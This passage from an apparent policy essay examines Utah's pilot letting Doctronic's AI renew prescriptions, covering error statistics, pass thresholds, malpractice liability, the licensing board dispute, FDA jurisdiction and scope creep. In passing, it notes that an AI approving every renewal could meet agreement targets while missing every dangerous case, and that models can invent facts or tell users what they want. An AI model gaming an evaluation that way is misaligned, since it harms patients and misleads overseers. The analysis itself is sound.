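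Phase Two should provide better evidence, because physicians will review renewals only after they are made. The agreement requires physicians to review every renewal, but Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the company would sample 10 percent of cases in that phase. If each of the 1,000 patients renewed once, a 10 percent sample would cover about 100 renewals. Even if reviewers found no serious errors in that sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

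An outside security test also found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely.

### Small error rates at a large scale

Whyte warned that even a small error rate can harm many people once a system is widely used. The following numbers are invented to test that argument and are not estimates of Doctronic's performance.

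Whyte is right that a pilot of this size could easily miss a problem that would be obvious in wide use. Suppose that one AI renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm. The AI had completed about 600 renewals by September, and there would be a 55 percent chance that none of them caused serious harm. If 20,000 people used the service, in line with the founders' hopes for the first year, and each renewed one drug four times, the 80,000 renewals would seriously harm about 80 patients.

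Doctors with the same error rate would also harm 80 patients in 80,000 renewals, so a large number of harmed patients does not by itself show that the AI is worse than doctors. That depends on the difference between their rates. If the AI's rate were 1.5 per 1,000 and the doctors' were 1 per 1,000, the AI would harm 40 more people a year, or 40 fewer if the rates were reversed.

The difference between those two possibilities is so small that researchers would need nearly 80,000 renewals by the AI, and as many by doctors, to have a good chance of detecting it. Neither Utah nor Doctronic could have collected that much data in a year of Phase One. They could learn more from a few hundred difficult cases, such as patients on blood thinners with recent bleeding, because mistakes would be more common and reviewers would know what to look for.

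Whyte's argument leaves out an advantage of scale. Doctronic can correct a faulty rule for every patient at once, while changing the habits of thousands of doctors takes years. But someone has to discover the fault first, which is harder if physicians review only a small sample and patients' own doctors get no alert.

### What counts as passing

The agreement names measures for each phase but sets no score that Doctronic must reach. According to News From The States, officials said they could modify or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. Without a published number, nobody outside the state and the company can tell what would count as failure. This could matter because AP News reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

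Utah was more specific in its similar agreement with Legion Health for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of that agreement, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

Doctronic's published results would not meet the 98 percent mark. If the first reviewer disagreed with 9 percent of 250 recommended renewals, there would be about 22 disagreements. Even the more generous figure of 97 percent, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it, is below that mark. The comparison is rough because Legion has a much narrower drug list and may count disagreements differently under its agreement. Still, it is hard to see why Doctronic, whose broader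 list includes blood thinners and heart drugs, should have no public pass mark.

A defender of the Doctronic agreement could argue, with some justification, that nobody knew in October 2025 what a reasonable score would be. If the state's slides are right that physicians agree with the AI about as often as with each other, and that rate is around 91 percent, a 98 percent target requires more agreement than two doctors normally reach. An AI that copied one careful doctor perfectly could fail when another careful doctor reviewed it. Legion might still pass because its cases are simpler or because its reviewers object only to clear mistakes. Its reviewers might also defer to the AI, and the target gives the company a reason to prefer reviewers who do.

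A high agreement score is also easy to reach when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose one patient in 200 should not get a renewal. An AI that approved everyone would disagree with a perfect reviewer about once in 250 requests and five times in 1,000. It would meet both of Legion's thresholds even though it had missed every patient who should not get a renewal.

Utah could set a separate passing standard for those patients. It could use the same unsafe test renewals that could check whether reviewers are paying attention. The AI would have to escalate nearly all of them, and a limit on unnecessary escalations would keep it from passing by escalating every request.

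## Who answers when a renewal harms a patient

The critics' second claim was that nobody is properly accountable for the AI's decisions. When a doctor's prescription injures someone, the patient can normally sue and the state can discipline the doctor. Utah's agreement with Doctronic keeps the right to sue but gives up much of the power to discipline. The value of the right to sue depends largely on the terms Doctronic's patients accept and on questions that courts have not yet answered.

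### Lawsuits and licenses

A patient who sues for malpractice generally must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor fell short of what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. The duty comes from the doctor-patient relationship. Other doctors usually testify about what careful practice requires. If the patient wins, the doctor's insurer normally pays.

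Utah's Division of Professional Licensing can discipline a doctor even if nobody sues, and it can suspend the doctor's license to protect future patients. It can also act against anyone who practices medicine without a license, which an AI would be doing if it renewed prescriptions on its own.

### What Utah gave up

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division promises not to treat AI renewals as unlicensed practice, but only while the company keeps to the agreement. The promise covers only the renewals described in the company's proposal, so the division can still pursue other misconduct.

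The waiver for clinicians protects only those who rely on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. It covers unprofessional conduct as well as unlicensed practice. (For physicians, the printed text cites a section of Title 59 of the Utah Code, which is about taxes. The link behind it leads to the right section in Title 58, so this is probably just a typing error.)

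A named prescriber who phones a patient about a doubtful answer has had direct contact and so loses the protection, while one who never looks at the request keeps it. There is some logic to this, since a doctor who steps in has taken on part of the decision, but the waiver makes it safer for a doctor to stay out of a case than to check it.

One clause of the agreement preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed by the AI, which would include patients' claims against doctors and pharmacists. Another specifically preserves claims against Doctronic. The licensing division is the only part of the state government that gave up its remedies against the company.

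Doctronic must also hold the Office of AI Policy and the licensing division harmless from claims arising from the pilot. If a patient sued the state for allowing the renewals, the company would have to cover the cost. This protects taxpayers only while Doctronic can pay, and an injured patient would also be seeking money from the company. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources", but its list of the company's duties does not mention insurance.

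According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI*, the state's AI law defines regulatory mitigation to include restitution to users and, where applicable, civil fines. Utah could have asked for these terms, but the Doctronic agreement includes neither. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate.

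The AI is exempt from the duty to give patients their medical records. This could make a claim harder to prove, because an injured patient would have to show what the AI asked and how the patient answered. The company promises in its protocol to log every decision and keep the log "available for review", but it does not specify who may review it. But privacy law still applies under the agreement, and federal law generally lets patients see the records their health care providers hold. A patient who brought a claim could also demand the logs. Patients could therefore probably get the evidence, but perhaps not as easily as they could at an ordinary telehealth clinic.

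### The insurance policy and the terms of service

Doctronic answered the January critics by pointing to its malpractice policy, which Fortune (2026) reported was supposed to hold the AI to a doctor's legal standard. Doctronic also tells patients that the program carries malpractice insurance.

Courts and legislatures, not insurance policies, set the legal standard for what a company owes its patients. An insurer pays only what its client owes or agrees to pay in a settlement. The policy is still valuable because a young company might not be able to pay a large award itself.

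Doctronic's terms of service included a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy quoted in its memorandum of 6 May. Under the same paragraph, the service created no doctor-patient relationship, and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at the time, so a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

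If courts had enforced those terms, the insurer would have had almost nothing to pay. They might have refused, as American courts often have when patients agreed to give up malpractice claims before treatment. Even an unenforceable clause can harm patients, because those who read it may never call a lawyer.

The office wrote that Doctronic was in practice making the kind of clinical judgments that expose doctors to malpractice claims. It asked for three main changes to Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, which the company has since rewritten. The current version has a separate article for Utah renewals.

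| What the state asked for in May | What the current terms provide for Utah renewals |
|---|---|
| Remove the malpractice waiver and do not replace it | No malpractice waiver |
| Delete the denial of a doctor-patient relationship | Patients have a relationship with the physician of record |
| Lift the cap of $200 or six months of fees | That cap does not apply, but the limits of the company's insurance now cap its liability |

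The state also objected to several related clauses, including 5.2(14), and an earlier revision of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* shows why. That clause forbids users to rely on the service unless a physician promptly reviews the AI's output, but a fully automated renewal depends on patients relying on it without that review. The revision limited the rule to Doctronic's free chatbot.

Doctronic therefore made the changes the state wanted, but the new cap could be generous or small, because the clause gives no figure for the insurance limits. It is also unclear whether each patient could claim up to the limit or all of them would share it. The $200 cap applies to the company's liability "to you", but the sentence about insurance refers to its "aggregate liability" for claims about renewals. If a faulty rule in the software injured twenty people, the company might argue that they had to divide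 a single policy limit.

Other restrictions remain, and the May memorandum did not specifically ask Doctronic to remove them. Patients must take most disputes to a private arbitrator, although small claims can still go to court. In arbitration, they give up a jury trial, and they cannot join a class action. They can opt out only by sending written notice to a San Francisco address within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. The terms also rule out punitive damages and "consequential" losses, a category the company might try to extend to lost wages.

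New York law governs the patient's contract with Doctronic, even though the patient and the pharmacy must be in Utah. The state got better terms for itself, since its disputes with the company go to a court in Salt Lake County under Utah law.

### One injury under two sets of rules

Suppose a 70-year-old man takes spironolactone and lisinopril for heart failure. Both drugs can raise potassium, and his kidneys have weakened since his last blood test. The AI asks whether he has had the tests he needs, he truthfully says yes, and it recommends renewing spironolactone for 90 days. Three weeks later, high potassium disturbs his heart rhythm and leaves him with a lasting injury. A new blood test before the renewal would have revealed the danger.

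| Possible defendant | Phase One | Phase Three |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing doctor | Open to a lawsuit and to discipline | Usually nobody reviews the renewal |
| Named prescriber | Open to a lawsuit, but not to discipline for only lending a name | The same |
| Doctronic | Open to a claim, usually in arbitration, with no license to lose | The same |
| Pharmacist | Open to a lawsuit and to discipline | The same |

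In Phase One, his most straightforward claim is against the doctor who approved the renewal without a potassium result. Doctronic's reviewers sometimes wanted lab results before agreeing to a renewal, so his lawyer could argue that a careful reviewer would have asked for them here too. The doctor could reply that busy clinics often renew such drugs without checking recent tests, as the state argued in defending the pilot. Medical experts would then have to testify about whether that practice is acceptable or only common.

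The state could probably discipline this doctor as well, because the waiver covers clinicians who only lend their names, and assessing a request is more than that. If the named prescriber is someone else, the man would have a weaker claim against that person because this doctor made the decision.

He could also accuse Doctronic of designing a poor questionnaire, since the company asked whether the tests took place but not what they showed. Under Doctronic's terms, patients do not have to cover the company's costs in claims over "negligent design or operation of the Company's technology," unless they knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information. He told the truth, but a patient who had hidden a symptom might owe the company money.

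Doctronic would probably defend itself by pointing to the doctor's approval. The physicians belong to affiliated professional corporations, not to Doctronic, so the company could argue that an independent professional made the final decision. The man's lawyer would answer that the doctor relied on information Doctronic's system had collected.

The man would have the weakest case against the pharmacist, because an interaction alert would mean little without his potassium result. His case would be stronger if the pharmacist knew about his kidney trouble and filled the prescription anyway. The agreement's waiver for clinicians covers only those who work for Doctronic, so it does not protect an independent pharmacist.

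In Phase Three, the same renewal would go straight to the pharmacy, with at most a one-in-ten chance that a doctor would see it in the monthly sample. By then the man might be in the hospital. If a doctor did see the renewal in time and missed the problem, the man could try to sue that doctor. Otherwise, he could try to sue only the named prescriber, the company and the pharmacist.

The rewritten terms strengthen the patient's claim against the named prescriber. Under them, a renewal "constitutes the practice of medicine by that physician", whether or not the physician looked at it, so the patient could easily show that the physician owed him a duty of care. It would be harder to show what a physician who never saw the request did wrong. The patient would have to argue that a careful physician would not authorize spironolactone renewals unseen, or that the rules the AI followed were inadequate.

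Medicine already has something similar in standing orders, which let a nurse give vaccines on a doctor's authority without asking the doctor about each patient. A doctor who signs a careless standing order can be at fault for the order itself. The terms apply the same idea to the AI, describing it as working "under that physician's protocol". But Doctronic's clinical team wrote the drug list and the company built the system, so the named physician may be held responsible for rules they did not write and cannot change.

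That makes Doctronic the most obvious defendant in Phase Three. It chose the questions, and its software made the decision. The company could still argue that the named physician practiced medicine and that it only supplied the technology. It already takes this position on video visits, where its terms make the physicians and their group "solely responsible" for medical care.

On paper, the terms partly meet Whyte's demand that physicians remain responsible for clinical decisions, since every renewal has a physician who can be sued. But the division has agreed not to discipline a prescriber who only lent a name, and neither the company nor its software has a medical license to revoke. Utah could end the whole agreement, which would protect more patients than suspending one doctor, but it seems unlikely to do so over a single bad renewal. An error that would put a doctor's license at risk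 elsewhere might therefore have no professional consequences for anyone in the pilot.

### What the courts have not decided

In March, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, wrote in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that it was unclear who would be accountable for errors, because Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for the system. She called for a clear framework. The new terms remove the disclaimer she criticized, at least for renewals in Utah.

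In June, Mello told Marketplace that it was unclear whether a company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). "The courts have not worked that out," she said, mainly because hardly anyone had brought them such a case. She knew of few such claims on the way. She considered most of the pilot's drugs low risk but warned about scope creep.

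It is unsettled which kind of law applies. If a court treats the AI like a doctor, the patient has to show that it fell below the standard of careful practice. If the court treats it like a product, the patient may instead have to show that its design was defective, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. For the man with high potassium, the first approach would depend on what a good doctor would have done about his blood test, and the second on whether Doctronic could reasonably have built a system that required the test result.

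Doctronic's arbitration clause could delay an answer to the question Mello describes. Arbitrators usually decide cases in private, and their decisions do not bind later courts. If most injured patients go to arbitration, judges may rarely hear the question. But the clause names only the patient and the company, so a lawsuit against the physician or pharmacist might still reach a public court.

The AI's role could also affect claims against drug manufacturers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescriber, who is supposed to pass on what matters. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that the doctrine works differently when an AI assists a clinician than when it advises patients directly. Phase One resembles the first situation, because a doctor stands between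 the AI and the patient. Phase Three is closer to the second, because the named prescriber is legally an intermediary but may never have thought about the patient's risks.

Etkin and Joralemon consider another consequence more urgent. They argue that ordinary malpractice law may require clinicians to ask patients whether they have received prescribing advice from an AI. In Utah, this could bring the patient's own doctor, who gets no alert from Doctronic, into a lawsuit. If the man had seen his cardiologist a week after the renewal, his lawyer might ask why the cardiologist did not find out that he was still getting spironolactone without a recent blood test.

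### How prescribers would assign the blame

The pilot depends on doctors willing to put their names on the AI's renewals, and many prescribers may not be willing. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians authorized to prescribe about AI that prescribes without a clinician signing off on each decision. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. The researchers emailed a short online questionnaire to lists at several institutions.

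Support was highest, at 23.5 percent or about 32 people, for letting AI refill low-risk drugs for patients without complex medical problems, the task closest to Utah's pilot. It fell to 14 percent for patients with complex problems. No more than about 5 percent supported AI refills of high-risk drugs or new prescriptions of any kind. Unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't seem to explain the low support, since 86 percent already used AI at work.

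These percentages are a poor guide to American prescribers as a whole. Most respondents came from a single university-affiliated hospital system, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. LaRocco and colleagues thought the results probably leaned negative. The 23.5 percent also doesn't show support for the pilot, because Doctronic's formulary includes both low-risk and higher-risk drugs. A clinician might accept AI refills of loratadine and oppose them for apixaban.

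Two thirds of respondents would not permit AI prescribing unless the system stopped and called in a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. Doctronic's AI does escalate cases, but the agreement does not require its confidence to match how often it is right. The AI could therefore be confident in a wrong decision and fail to escalate a case that a clinician needed to see.

To study blame, the researchers described four cases in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the AI acted without alerting a clinician. In the other two, it escalated the case and reported its confidence, and the clinician agreed with the prescription. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the AI's developer, the regulator that cleared it, the health system that used it, the patient's clinician and the patient.

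On average, respondents held the three organizations more responsible than the two individuals in all four cases. The gap was least clear when the AI had low confidence and a clinician then approved its choice. When the AI acted alone, respondents blamed its developer 0.29 points more if it had been highly confident. They rated patients least responsible in every case, even though the patients had consented to the use of AI.

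The comparison averages the responsibility assigned to clinicians with that assigned to patients, whom respondents hardly blamed, so the clinician's own share could be much higher than the average suggests. Clinicians also have an obvious interest in placing responsibility elsewhere. Their answers show what they consider fair, but a court would apply the law and might well disagree.

Even so, the answers point to a problem for Phase Three. Respondents mostly blamed organizations when no clinician had seen the case, but Doctronic's terms count each renewal as the medical practice of a physician who may never see it. In their written comments, respondents worried most that clinicians would take the blame for the AI's mistakes by default. "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated," one wrote. Utah's waiver protects named prescribers from discipline, but they could still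 be sued over a decision they had no part in.

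## Who should approve an AI that prescribes

A patient can sue after a bad renewal, but Utah's Office of AI Policy and Division of Professional Licensing had to decide beforehand whether the AI was fit to renew prescriptions. By April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board was asking why they had approved it without the board's involvement, and physicians and lawyers elsewhere doubted that a state should make that decision alone.

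### The licensing board's letter

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, "pending further discussion". The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its chair, Alan Smith, told AP News that members found out from news reports in January. Speaking only for himself, he summed up the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it".

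The letter supported exploring AI in medicine but argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, so that someone can adjust the dose and look for side effects, contraindications and new interactions. Without that assessment, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The letter also asked that people with medical backgrounds review every proposal before launch.

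That claim is too strong for refills in the strict sense. It is more accurate for renewals, although busy clinics don't always make the assessment the board described. The letter also omitted that physicians were reviewing every renewal in Phase One, which made it easy for the state to answer.

Eight doctors and three physician assistants signed the letter. Two of the board's 14 members, Grant Madsen and Rachel MacKay, represent the public and did not sign, although Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* described all 14 as physicians. The letter is dated 20 April, but AP News dated it to March, when Zach Boyd of the Office of AI Policy attended a board meeting.

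### The state's reply

Boyd and Mark Steinagel of the licensing division replied the next day in a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce. They refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that it was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. That is a reasonable defense of Phase One, but it doesn't justify letting the AI go further, and the board had objected to the AI authorizing renewals at all.

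They also wrote that "several medical professionals" had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, many of which the state had adopted. KUER noted that the letter did not give the experts' overall conclusions, and the department did not immediately answer questions about them. A reviewer who suggests many changes may like the plan or may think it is far from ready.

The state's legal position was stronger. The board is advisory, and the department told KUER that the law did not require anyone to consult it. But the state could have asked for the board's advice without giving it a veto.

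In a footnote, Boyd and Steinagel objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of Utah's open meetings law. The board addressed this on 21 May by voting unanimously to ratify the letter and enter it into the record, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Madsen and MacKay were present and explained why they had not signed, but the minutes do not give their reasons, so they may have voted to make the letter official without agreeing with everything in it.

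The state's own vetting had been less open than the meetings it wanted the board to hold. Under the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy treats a company's application as a protected record, although the office later published the agreement with Doctronic's proposal attached.

### What the agreement promised the board

In that proposal, Doctronic wrote that the pilot would let the state medical board learn from the experience and craft policies, and that performance benchmarking results "will be shared with the state medical board". The state accepted that promise when it signed the agreement in October 2025.

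Boyd and Steinagel did not mention this promise in April. They invited the board to review the data "as it becomes available", as though this were a new offer. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had already received two monthly reports, which the agreement requires to include how often physicians agree with the AI.

The promise sets no deadline, does not specify whether Doctronic or the state must share the results, and gives the board no say in what happens next. The state began to keep it when Boyd summarized the early results in his slides for the board, but the slides contain no percentages or case counts. The board was supposed to help judge the pilot and would have needed both.

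### The state's clinical advisers

AP News reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot. The state has since assembled a larger group of outside advisers and listed 12 of them in its slides. Five are physicians, and the others include a pharmacist, a physician assistant, a state legislator and a partner at an investment firm. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who criticized Doctronic's liability terms, is also a member.

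The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* says that members review proposals for clinical appropriateness, help set standards of evidence and suggest safeguards, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy "makes every decision about whether a pilot goes forward". The office has also invited other health professionals to join a roster of reviewers through its *Call for Reviewers* (2026). The slides include a request for the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

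These advisers meet much of the board's demand that medically trained people review proposals before launch. They may also be better than the board at judging software, because several study or build medical AI. But some work in the industry whose products they assess, and the office can overrule them as easily as it can the board. If the office published their advice on each pilot, including any objections, outsiders could see when it overruled them.

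The board and the office discussed AI together on 18 June, with guests including the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national body for such boards. Doctronic had cited a 2024 federation document in its proposal and said the pilot aligned with the document's call for collaboration. According to the Utah Medical Board's minutes, Mark Staz of the federation said at the meeting that its guidance was for AI as a tool that assists a clinician, and that it had written none for autonomous use. The 2024 document does not endorse an AI that renews prescriptions alone, though it may well support collaboration.

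Jim Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" and skipped "should we do this". Members considered setting up a working group with the office, but the minutes record no vote on one.

### The American College of Physicians

A week later, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to urge the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. Unlike the board, the college did not ask for the pilot to stop. It has 163,000 members, including 1,827 internal medicine physicians in Utah.

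The college's letter describes what that evidence should contain more specifically than the doctors' other statements do. The college asked for tests in varied clinics with representative patients, and it argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety. Some of its requests overlap with what the pilot already does.

| What the college asked for | What the pilot has |
|---|---|
| Independent, peer-reviewed evidence | An outside review under way, and company studies planned for publication |
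| A measure of how often the AI misses significant problems | Agreement rates, with no check against patients' full records |
| A check for unequal effects on underserved groups | Planned for a later stage |
| Reports of harm and near misses | Reports of complaints and of harm the company learns about |
| Doctors and patients who know when AI is involved | Notice to the patient and pharmacist, but no alert to the patient's own doctor |
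| Clear responsibility for harm | Revised terms that name a physician for each renewal |

The lack of a measure of overlooked problems matters most because, without one, even a long and uneventful Phase One would not answer the college's main question.

The letter is less clear about what should happen if Doctronic passed. The college objected to renewals without "contemporaneous" physician review, which would rule out Phases Two and Three as designed. It also wanted "appropriate physician oversight" of autonomous renewals once evidence supported them. If that means a doctor must approve each case, no amount of evidence would allow the AI to renew prescriptions on its own. If reviewing a sample of cases would be enough, the college and the state disagree mainly about how much proof is needed first.

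### A practitioner or a device

American states decide who may practice medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency regulates only some health AI as a device. An AI that renews prescriptions does a job that states reserve for license holders, but it is also a product that a company supplies for treating patients, so both the states and the FDA could have authority over it.

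Doctronic and Utah treat the AI as part of medical practice. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) likewise attributes the FDA's inaction largely to the fact that it does not regulate medical practice, and welcomes the result as good for patients. That limit on the FDA's authority is real, but it normally protects decisions by licensed people. A cardiologist decides which patient needs a pacemaker, and the FDA still reviews the pacemaker. Doctronic's AI would have to resemble the cardiologist more than the pacemaker to stay outside the FDA's authority, but it has no medical license.

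Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah who also trained in medicine, told KUER that the AI falls under the definition of a device. Bressman reached the same conclusion from the FDA's guidance. Federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but according to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, exempt software must let clinicians independently review and understand its recommendations. Phase One comes closest to meeting that requirement because a physician reviews each renewal. In Phase Three, most renewals would have no clinician review.

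Utah's agreement leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission the pilot needs. If the FDA decided that the AI was an unapproved device, Utah's waiver would not protect the company. Doctronic's executives would not tell AP News whether they had sought permission. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said, "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side."

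Aaron complained that neither the federal nor the state checks were in use. Utah had waived the license requirement, and the FDA had not stepped in. He thought the state should suspend the program and redesign it.

In July an FDA spokesperson told AP News that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. Yet DHInsights (2026) reported that month that the FDA had cleared software that uses a language model to help people with type 2 diabetes manage their medicines. The software was made by UpDoc, a startup based at Stanford Medicine, and the agency may not count it as a chatbot. It can adjust doses, which Doctronic's agreement forbids, so a company with a product at least as ambitious went through federal review first.

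The FDA published its latest thinking on devices that use generative AI in an August discussion paper. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, describes a grid for judging risk. One axis runs from software that only informs people to software that acts by itself, and the other runs from limited to severe consequences. Phase Three would fall near the autonomous end of the first axis. Its place on the second would depend on the drug, with far less severe consequences for an allergy pill than for a blood thinner.

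The paper also proposes testing such products somewhat like medical trainees. A company would first run its product through benchmarks, then confirm in clinical use that it works as intended. Evaluators would test the finished product that patients see, not only the general AI model underneath. The agency wrote that the usual method of checking a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical because generative AI can receive and produce too many different things.

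All of this was a request for comments, due by 19 October, and imposed no requirements. The FDA's announcement did not mention Doctronic.

### A license for AI

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, published the most complete alternative to Utah's approach three days before the board's letter. He objects to letting a company choose its own benchmarks, persuade a regulator that they are adequate, and study the results after launch, but he doesn't oppose AI prescribing itself.

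He argues that device rules suit software with a narrow job, such as reading one kind of scan, because testers can measure its performance on a finite set of tasks. A generative model can interpret laboratory results, advise on doses and counsel patients, which makes it more like a clinician. Licensing was designed for workers with broad skills, who are tested before they start and monitored afterwards.

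Bressman bases his proposal on the history of his own profession, medicine. In the late nineteenth century, American patients chose among practitioners with very uneven training. The Flexner Report of 1910 showed how much medical schools varied, and the reforms that followed gave states a fairly consistent set of requirements, which national bodies oversee. Bressman wants a central authority and shared tests for AI too. Passing a medical exam would no longer be enough, because models that pass can still invent facts, give users the answers they want, or respond unpredictably in real use.

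A company can replace its AI model overnight, whereas a licensed doctor remains the same person. An AI license would therefore have to cover a particular version, and someone would have to decide which updates require a new test. Testing every small correction would make companies slow to fix faults, but without any retesting the license would soon apply to a product that no longer existed.

The FDA's August paper took up part of this idea, citing studies that favor regulating AI through exams, supervised practice and periodic reevaluation. But it keeps AI under device law, so the AI would be an authorized product, not a license holder. Boyd's slides go further in listing "physician licensure" for AI among four possible long-term systems. Under that system, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the licensing division would handle enforcement.

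### Whether the evidence can come first

The state and Bressman therefore agree on more than their dispute suggests, but they differ on when the data should be collected. Bressman told AP News that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the service started, and that officials were "mostly" accepting the company's word. Boyd has argued that without the sandbox nobody in Utah could legally collect such data. In a blog post quoted by Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's founders wrote, "We'll earn the right to operate fully autonomously by proving that we should."

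Medical training offers some support for their view. New doctors treat real patients long before they are allowed to work alone, because no exam can show how they will handle a ward at night. Phase One resembles this supervised period, with a senior doctor checking every decision. But residents reach the ward after years of testing by people who don't employ them, whereas Doctronic's published evidence when the pilot began came from its own study of urgent care visits.

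Much of the evidence Bressman wanted also did not require a waiver. Doctronic could have run its AI alongside clinics during ordinary prescription renewals. The AI would have recorded the decision it would have made, the clinic's doctor would have decided without seeing it, and no patient's treatment would have changed. Researchers could also have tested the AI on old cases in which the patient turned out to have needed a different drug. Either method could have revealed missed problems before anyone relied on the AI's answers.

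A silent test can't answer every question. Patients may answer a chatbot differently when it controls whether they get their pills, and nobody can learn how pharmacists respond to AI renewals until pharmacists receive some. The state's argument for a live trial holds for these questions, but it doesn't explain why the easier questions had to wait. A live trial also has to be good enough to answer its questions, and Aaron warned that Utah might end up with both harmed patients and poor data.

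Utah has since begun to write permanent rules. On 24 November the Office of AI Policy posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session, prepared with Representative Dave Shallenberger. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that it sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
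- A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards.
- An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review".

Doctronic's three phases seem to fit these classes in order. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, neither Phase Two's later checks nor Phase Three's sampled reviews would count. The American College of Physicians made a similar argument in June. The office describes the draft's language as "not set in stone".

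### Whether doctors are protecting their income

Some supporters of AI prescribing think the safety warnings hide an economic motive. Adam Meier directs health policy at the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank that wrote a template for state bills to license AI medical services. He told AP News that whoever goes first will face attacks because of "economic interests, concerns about the workforce and what that's going to mean for jobs".

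The charge has some basis, since only license holders may prescribe and they benefit from keeping it that way. Every signer of the board's letter was a doctor or a physician assistant, and the board's two public members did not sign. In the history Bressman admires, the reforms after the Flexner Report also closed many medical schools, including most of those that trained Black physicians, and left the remaining doctors with fewer competitors. Oskowitz imagines AI doing enough routine work for each doctor to manage thousands more patients, and a primary care doctor could reasonably see that as a threat.

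Lost income is a weak explanation for doctors' objections to AI renewals, though. Doctors earn nothing from most of the renewals they approve by message, and many would gladly stop handling them. If income were the main concern, doctors would have more reason to fight the cheap video visits that Doctronic already sells. The American College of Physicians also welcomed AI that reduces paperwork. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that runs no clinics, wrote to Boyd on 13 May to support the board's call for suspension.

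Meier's side has interests too. The Cicero Institute was founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Doctronic stands to gain far more from autonomous renewals than any one doctor stands to lose. The licensing board wrote in April that the state had let "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. Boyd and Steinagel replied that the state had no interest in any company's finances. Neither the board nor Meier offered evidence for their claims about the other side's motives.

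Doctors' warnings about a drug can be correct even if the doctors also want to protect their jobs. AP News reported that the state removed drugs from the list in response to safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats.

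## Whether the pilot set a precedent

The critics' third claim was that a narrow permission would widen. Steinbrook predicted this in January, and Michelle Mello warned about scope creep in June. By October, Utah had agreed to let AI renew psychiatric drugs and start acne treatment, so the state's permission has widened, although Doctronic's own has narrowed.

### What scope creep means

When a regulator lets a company use a new tool for one narrow task, it usually examines the tool closely. Once people are used to the tool, a company asks to do slightly more with it. The regulator then tends to compare the request with what it already allows rather than with the original rule. Each step looks small and gets less scrutiny than it would have on its own. After enough steps, the tool does work that nobody would have approved at the start.

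An exception can be widened without bad faith. In its May memorandum, Utah defended Doctronic by citing the rule on emergency refills. That rule is an exception meant for a pharmacist covering a short gap, and Utah used it as a reason to let software renew drugs for months.

The critics' prediction holds only if scrutiny fell as regulators allowed more. Expansion alone doesn't prove it, because a regulator may also allow more in response to good early results.

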